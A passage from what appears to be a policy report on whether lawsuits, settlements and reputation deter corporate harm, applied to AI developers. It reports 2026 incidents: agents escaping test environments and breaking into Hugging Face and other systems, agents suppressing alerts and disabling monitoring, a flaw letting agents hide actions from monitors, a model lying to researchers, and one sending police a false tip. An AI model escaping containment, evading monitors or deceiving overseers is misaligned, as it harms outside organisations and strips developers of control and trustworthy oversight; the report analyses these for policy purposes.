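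The changes to Meta's products may matter more than the money. Users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and won't be able to use the apps between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent agrees. Meta must hide the number of likes on their posts, ban cosmetic surgery filters for them, and offer them a feed without algorithmic personalisation. It must also give an independent auditor extensive access to its information, and the auditor can speak directly to the attorneys general. Engstrom thinks some of these changes would have been hard to achieve through legislation.

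While the case was pending, Meta began moving teenagers on Instagram into restricted accounts in September 2024. These accounts reminded them to leave after an hour and muted notifications at night. The lawsuits may have encouraged this change, but so may angry parents and members of Congress who were drafting new rules. At the trial, the states pointed out that few teenagers had used an earlier break-reminder feature, even though Instagram's head had promoted it in public. That is a good reason to have an auditor check the measures a company promises.

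Unlike ordinary damages, the settlement's terms also depend on what Meta's competitors do. If YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar terms, Meta's two-hour limit falls to one hour and its payments increase. NPR interprets this as a way to protect Meta if its rivals refuse. States could use the same method with AI companies. For example, OpenAI might agree to slower releases if the terms became stricter only once Google and Anthropic had joined.

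But the states relied on consumer protection and children's privacy laws, which didn't require them to prove negligence, and they had far more money and influence than an injured family. Thousands of private suits against social media companies continue. Millions of children were also still using the platforms during the case, so a settlement could reduce the alleged harm. After a pandemic or a huge cyberattack, an agreement like Meta's could only help prevent another one.

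### Whether reputation deters more than damages

Bad publicity might make companies careful even when damages are too small or come too late to do so. The main evidence comes from share prices. Researchers measure how far a company's market value falls when investors learn of wrongdoing, then subtract the fines and damages it can expect to pay. In fraud cases they also subtract how much false accounts had inflated that value. They treat the rest as the loss of reputation.

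For fraud, the loss of reputation is very large. Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin studied 585 companies that American regulators pursued for misleading investors between 1978 and 2002. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar, another 36 cents in legal penalties, and $2.71 from damage to its reputation, more than seven times the legal penalties.

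Studies of pollution have found a very different result. In 2005 Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly looked at 478 environmental violations and found that companies' values fell by about as much as the legal penalties, so almost none of the loss was reputational. John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo studied British companies that financial regulators had punished. They found that companies that had wronged their customers or investors suffered a reputational loss almost nine times the fine, while those that had wronged anyone else suffered no such loss.

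The likely reason is that customers and investors who have been cheated expect the company to cheat them again, whereas people who buy frying pans don't necessarily care whether a factory pollutes a river. Executives may also have little to fear personally. By the time national newspapers began covering PFOA, 19 of DuPont's 29 directors from 1984 had died or retired, and Shapira and Zingales found no coverage that blamed the executives responsible. Charles Holliday, who ran DuPont for most of the 2000s, later chaired Bank of America and Shell, and Shell praised his commitment to sustainability.

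These studies have two important weaknesses. A share price also reflects anything else investors learn from the news, such as that the business was less profitable than they had thought, so the remainder may not all be reputational damage. The studies also measure what companies lost after getting caught, but don't show that fear of the loss made anyone more careful. Every company in them had misbehaved despite that risk.

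So the claim that reputation deters more than damages seems true mainly when companies harm people they do business with. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* supports this on theoretical grounds, arguing that market pressure adds much less to liability when an accident hurts outsiders. If a chatbot harms a teenager who uses it, other parents may cancel their subscriptions, but most victims of a biological attack would never have dealt with the developer.

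However, customers may leave only to protect themselves. If an AI agent escaped from a test and attacked a hospital, every company using that agent would worry about its own systems. But if a terrorist misused a model to make a weapon, a bank that used the same model to write software might see no danger to itself. Concern for reputation would then deter developers least in misuse cases, where victims would also find it hardest to win in court.

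### Which conditions an AI catastrophe would meet

Liability seems to have worked best when people could soon trace the harm to its cause, the company could pay, similar accidents happened often, and precautions were cheap. Texas wells met all of these conditions except the ability to pay, which the insurance rule partly provided. DuPont could pay and had a cheap precaution, but the harm was slow and its victims didn't know the chemical existed.

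People could probably trace the harm quickly after a cyberattack by a developer's own agent, but often could not after an attack with a biological weapon.

The richest developers could pay for all but the largest disasters, so in that respect they look more like Meta than like a small oil company. A newer company might be unable to pay even for a much smaller accident. The Texas and *Bestfoods* studies suggest that such companies take less care in practice as well as in economic models.

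Of the conditions that have helped liability deter accidents, repetition is the one a catastrophe most clearly lacks. Anaesthesiologists could learn from hundreds of similar injuries, and an insurer could see which anaesthesiologists had more accidents. A developer with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one, so its managers could neglect safety for a decade and still appear to have been right. Developers could learn from smaller failures, such as the intrusions of 2026, which happen more often. Weil's proposed damages for near misses would also make developers pay for such failures. But a company that expects to pay for the problems it discovers may stop looking for them, as DuPont's refusal to do its study suggests.

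Some useful precautions against AI disasters are cheap, such as cutting a test machine off from the internet, keeping better logs or hiring people to review dangerous accounts. The evidence from other industries gives some reason to expect lawsuits to encourage such precautions, especially when managers regularly see the need for them because of ordinary accidents. It gives much less reason to expect lawsuits to make a developer delay a profitable model for six months because of a disaster that may never happen. DuPont wouldn't spend $1 million a year to protect a town's drinking water from a chemical that its own employees regarded as the company's "number one legal issue."

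## What AI companies changed after lawsuits and after incidents

DuPont's internal documents let researchers reconstruct what its executives were thinking. Nobody has a comparable record for the AI companies, so outsiders have to use dates, public statements and what rivals were doing at the time to judge why the companies changed.

### Protections for teenagers

Character.AI announced its first safety changes within a day of Megan Garcia's suit in October 2024. They included stricter filters for minors, a pop-up that pointed users who mentioned self-harm to a crisis line, and a reminder after an hour of use. The company announced its biggest change, a ban on open-ended conversations between minors and its characters, on October 29, 2025, and the ban took effect on November 25. By the time of the announcement, more families had sued, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer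 protection law, had demanded information from Character.AI and six other companies, and two senators had just introduced a bill to keep AI companions away from minors. Character.AI's explanation cited news reports and questions from regulators rather than the lawsuits.

OpenAI moved faster, publishing plans for parental controls on August 26, 2025, the day Adam Raine's parents sued, and releasing the controls on September 29. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT won't work, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages to apply the protections to teenagers who hadn't given their age. But the lawsuit wasn't the only pressure on OpenAI. Forty-four attorneys general had written to AI companies about children's safety the day before the suit, and Adam's father testified to the Senate three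 weeks after it.

Meta also restricted its chatbots, although no family appears to have been suing it over one at the time. On August 14, 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Fifteen days later, Meta said it was training them to avoid such conversations with teenagers and to stop discussing self-harm with them. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters. Meta went about as far as the companies that families had sued, which suggests that publicity and political pressure could have produced much of the change at OpenAI too. But Meta also had reason to worry about lawsuits, since it was already fighting the states over Instagram and its lawyers could see the lawsuits against Character.AI.

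### Reporting threats to the police

OpenAI changed its rules on violent threats before any Tumbler Ridge family sued. Ten days after the shooting, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI staff had debated whether to call the police about the shooter's account. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, then summoned the company's representatives to Ottawa. On February 26, sixteen days after the shooting, OpenAI told him that it would report accounts more readily, even if a user hadn't discussed a target, method and time. It also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. OpenAI said it would have reported the shooter's account under the new rules. The first family sued less than two weeks later.

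The lawsuits can't have caused this change, but fear of them might have, since any lawyer could have predicted that the victims' relatives would sue. Still, a damaging newspaper report and an angry government would probably have been enough to cause it even without that fear.

American evidence law generally bars plaintiffs from using a repair made after an accident to prove that a company was negligent before it. This removes one reason a company might have for keeping its old rules. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's Supreme Court held that the state's version of this rule doesn't apply to strict liability claims over defective products. The rule also usually doesn't protect a company's report on what went wrong, so a company that expects a negligence suit may face less legal risk from fixing a problem than from explaining it.

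### The intrusions of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and spent about two and a half days inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports that investigations by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found that about 700 agents took part. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents also entered four other services. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets.

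Other developers had similar problems. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests dating back to April. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* names Google as another company that later reported unauthorised access during an evaluation.

According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days after the July intrusion. The company has since acknowledged that its monitoring didn't cover every run in which a model could use tools.

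### Two pauses and a shelved release

Immediately after the intrusion, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon resumed a more limited version of this work. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for doing tasks well, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

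OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the intrusion and to preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's Preparedness Framework, its main safety document. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also began rewriting that framework.

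OpenAI said the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research." Its new monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who are expected to stop the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

On September 20, another agent escaped during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Detection within minutes is a large improvement on hearing about an attack from the victim. But if the two-hour figure is right, staff took much longer to intervene than OpenAI's August rule seems to allow.

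OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models and using them internally. It resumed on October 1, after 11 days, according to the company statement quoted in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to escape. They found several ways to reach the live internet, and the company says it has closed them. It also barred its research models from the internet.

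Outsiders can't fully check those repairs. METR and Redwood had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told both groups it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that neither had verified this.

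In late September OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. It said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization," according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had also tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

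The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, a few days before Anthropic's shares began trading. Astra cheated far less often than two rivals' models in Gray Swan's tests. The extra weeks may have helped, but without a score for GPT-6.1 we can't tell how much.

Anthropic said on August 31 that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking ability and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. These changes don't seem to have ended its problems. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that in October Anthropic's models were caught trying to access government websites, and that one sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

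### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down together and committed his company to embedded evaluators. Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment. Embedded evaluators could matter, since the METR and Redwood review found weaknesses that OpenAI hadn't announced. But each company still decides how much its evaluators can see and publish.

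The White House accord followed on September 29. In it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

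The signatories met officials again on December 3 and agreed on deadlines. They are to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. They also "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the January deadline, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

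Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that the accord has a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells AI audits, so it could gain from stricter requirements, but a California Senate committee had a similar worry about private certifiers.

### The changes in order

Delays in the table run from the filing date for the lawsuits and from July 13, when the activity ended, for the July intrusion.

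| Change | Event before it | Delay | Other pressures | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI's first safeguards, October 2024 | Garcia's suit | A day at most | News coverage | Overtaken by the 2025 ban |
| Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors, November 2025 | Garcia's suit | 13 months | FTC, Senate bill, more suits | Apparently in force |
| OpenAI's parental controls, September 2025 | The Raines' suit | 34 days | FTC, Senate, attorneys general | Kept and extended |
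| OpenAI's rules on reporting threats, February 2026 | Tumbler Ridge shooting | 16 days | News report, Canadian government | Apparently in force |
| OpenAI's two-week training pause, announced August 18, 2026 | Hugging Face intrusion | 36 days | Astra's hacking ability | Ended; new monitoring remained |
| Anthropic's suspensions, announced August 31, 2026 | Its disclosure of three intrusions | 32 days | Publicity about OpenAI | Training pause over; status of the tests unclear |
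| Pledges on embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Hugging Face intrusion | 2 months | Public calls to slow down | Early stages |
| OpenAI's second pause, September 2026 | Escape during training | Same day | News of earlier intrusions | Ended October 1 |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, late September 2026 | OpenAI's internal tests | Unclear | Recent escape, customers' needs | Successor released November 17 |
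| White House accord, September 2026 | Hugging Face intrusion | 11 weeks | Public opinion, states' investigations | Main deadlines still ahead |

The changes companies made after lawsuits have mostly lasted, while the pauses after incidents were meant to be temporary. This doesn't make lawsuits more effective, because the changes that followed them were easier to keep. A filter for teenagers costs little to maintain, especially for Character.AI, which said minors made up less than a tenth of its users. A developer that stops training its best models falls further behind its rivals every day.

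### What the companies were responding to

If a company made a change before a lawsuit was filed, that lawsuit didn't cause the change, but the threat of liability still could have, because deterrence is supposed to work before anyone sues. OpenAI was already defending many suits by July 2026, and its lawyers surely knew that an escaped agent could lead to another suit.

A better test would be an event that raised the companies' legal risk without attracting much public attention. Judge Conway's ruling in May 2025, which let Garcia's product claims proceed, comes fairly close. It received some press coverage but mattered most to lawyers. The ruling doesn't seem to have led to changes as large as those that followed the Raine suit and the Reuters report three months later. This is weak evidence, since companies may take months to build new features, but it suggests that publicity mattered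 more than legal risk alone.

Publicity and litigation are also hard to separate. The news coverage was about the Raines' complaint itself, which quoted their son's conversations with ChatGPT. A suit can therefore change a company's conduct within weeks even if the company never expects to lose. This works best when the victims are sympathetic and the evidence is easy to understand.

Damages look even less likely to explain the training pauses. If the work that OpenAI monitors uses $2 billion of computing a year, the monitoring costs $400 million. Under the earlier guesses, victims of a cyberattack by a developer's own agent have a 35% chance of making the developer pay. The monitoring would then pay for itself in avoided damages only if it prevented more than $1.1 billion in expected harm each year. Nobody has reported damage on that scale from the 2026 intrusions, so OpenAI was probably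 worried about much larger accidents or about something other than damages.

OpenAI had good reason to be alarmed for its own sake, much as nuclear utilities did after Three Mile Island. The California complaint alleges that swarms of OpenAI's agents also broke into the company's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. A developer that can't control agents inside its own network could lose its research, its models or its customers' trust.

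Customers probably mattered most in OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. A business that lets an agent use its email and files needs the agent to stay within its permissions, so OpenAI would have had reason to hold back the model even if nobody could sue.

Pressure from staff and the public was also growing. The complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. An Associated Press-NORC poll found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

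The companies' explanations deserve some caution. A developer gains from appearing responsible, and it won't readily say that it acted because it feared a lawsuit, since that could sound like an admission. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, so both also had to reassure investors. The August pause does fit OpenAI's stated reasons, because it stopped the kinds of work that had gone wrong and let other work continue.

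### Companies outside the intrusions

Meta and xAI don't appear to have reported intrusions like OpenAI's. Mark Zuckerberg said in mid-September that Meta had nevertheless delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, though he implied that the industry didn't need to slow down. xAI doesn't seem to have announced a comparable pause, and it released Grok 4.6 six days before OpenAI described its own pause. Meta and xAI both signed the accord.

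xAI has acted when its own product caused the scandal. In January 2026, people used Grok to make large numbers of sexualised images of real women and children. Within about two weeks, xAI blocked Grok on X from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator had opened an investigation.

This fits the view that companies respond mainly to their own disasters and learn less from those of other companies. But two companies are a small sample, and Meta's delay is evidence against it. The comparison is also biased, because a company that searched its records less thoroughly than OpenAI would look safer than it was. OpenAI found many of its incidents through a broad review of its models' past activity, and it has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

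Gray Swan's results don't separate the companies clearly either, because Google, which had reported an incident of its own, scored worst. Google's model was from its cheaper Flash line, so the scores partly reflect which models Gray Swan tested.

### Lawsuits over the intrusions

The intrusions led to lawsuits, but apparently no one whose systems the agents entered has sued for negligence. Hugging Face worked with OpenAI on the response and hasn't joined either of the two main cases.

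The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI on September 29. It wants a court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission and to make the company change its development practices. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit."

LASST must first show that it was harmed. It says it had to divert staff and money to educating regulators and the public about the intrusion. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' group that had used staff time to counter an insurer's policy. OpenAI can answer that warning people about dangerous technology is LASST's normal work.

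California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that it misled the public about its safeguards and created a public nuisance, meaning a danger to a whole community. Neither claim requires an injured victim. The state wants court-ordered changes, the return of profits, and penalties of $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singled the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in September that his office was examining Anthropic too, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, but he hasn't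 sued it over the intrusions.

The penalties could be tiny or very large, depending on what counts as a violation. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total, about four minutes' revenue for a developer that takes in $50 billion a year. But the court might count misleading statements instead. In 2022 a California appeals court approved $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, for about 240,000 violations at $1,250 each.

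California's case also shows that a company's safety disclosures can become evidence against it, even when they help other companies avoid the same failures. Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. But he also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. If he is right, litigation has at least given the state a way to demand what OpenAI withheld.

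By early December, the FTC's inquiry had produced demands for documents but apparently no complaint or settlement. The agency began the inquiry in the summer and sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14. Each is more than 50 pages long and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The agency also plans to question senior executives under oath. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable for harm when tests they set up lead to hacks.

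The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair practice. It can seek an order that governs the company's conduct, often for 20 years, and each later violation can bring a fine of more than $50,000. Regular inspections under such an order would probably matter more to a frontier developer than the fines.

### What this suggests about mass deaths

Events in the summer of 2026 suggest that a developer can stop risky training within a day of a serious failure, without waiting for a court, but will want to start again within weeks. OpenAI ended its second pause after repairing the weaknesses it had found, and its next release came 47 days later. If a similar accident killed many people, a pause would probably last longer, and the government might decide when it ended.

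But the response might be quite different if a terrorist had used a released model to make a weapon. The developer would have no faulty test environment to repair, and its own systems would still be safe. It could cut off suspicious users and train the model to refuse more requests, but pausing training wouldn't take the model away from anyone who already had its weights.

Deaths might also make companies less open. OpenAI let METR and Redwood investigate an intrusion that had injured nobody, but it might refuse a similar investigation if it faced $200 billion in claims. A company in that position could also take the desperate gamble that Ramakrishnan fears.

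It is just as hard to predict from a near miss how the government would respond to a mass-casualty incident. The accord's first firm deadline falls more than five months after the Hugging Face intrusion, and President Trump resisted calls to slow AI down. A mass-casualty incident could quickly change his position, or persuade Congress to protect the industry as it did the airlines.

Even 80 incidents without a known death don't show that the next one will be harmless. If the incidents were independent and equally dangerous, each incident's chance of killing somebody could still be as high as 3.7%, at the 95% confidence level. That figure is only a rough guide, because the real incidents varied widely and later models will be more capable.

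Weil's plan for near-miss damages also requires someone outside the company to learn of such incidents, and OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 by the time California sued.
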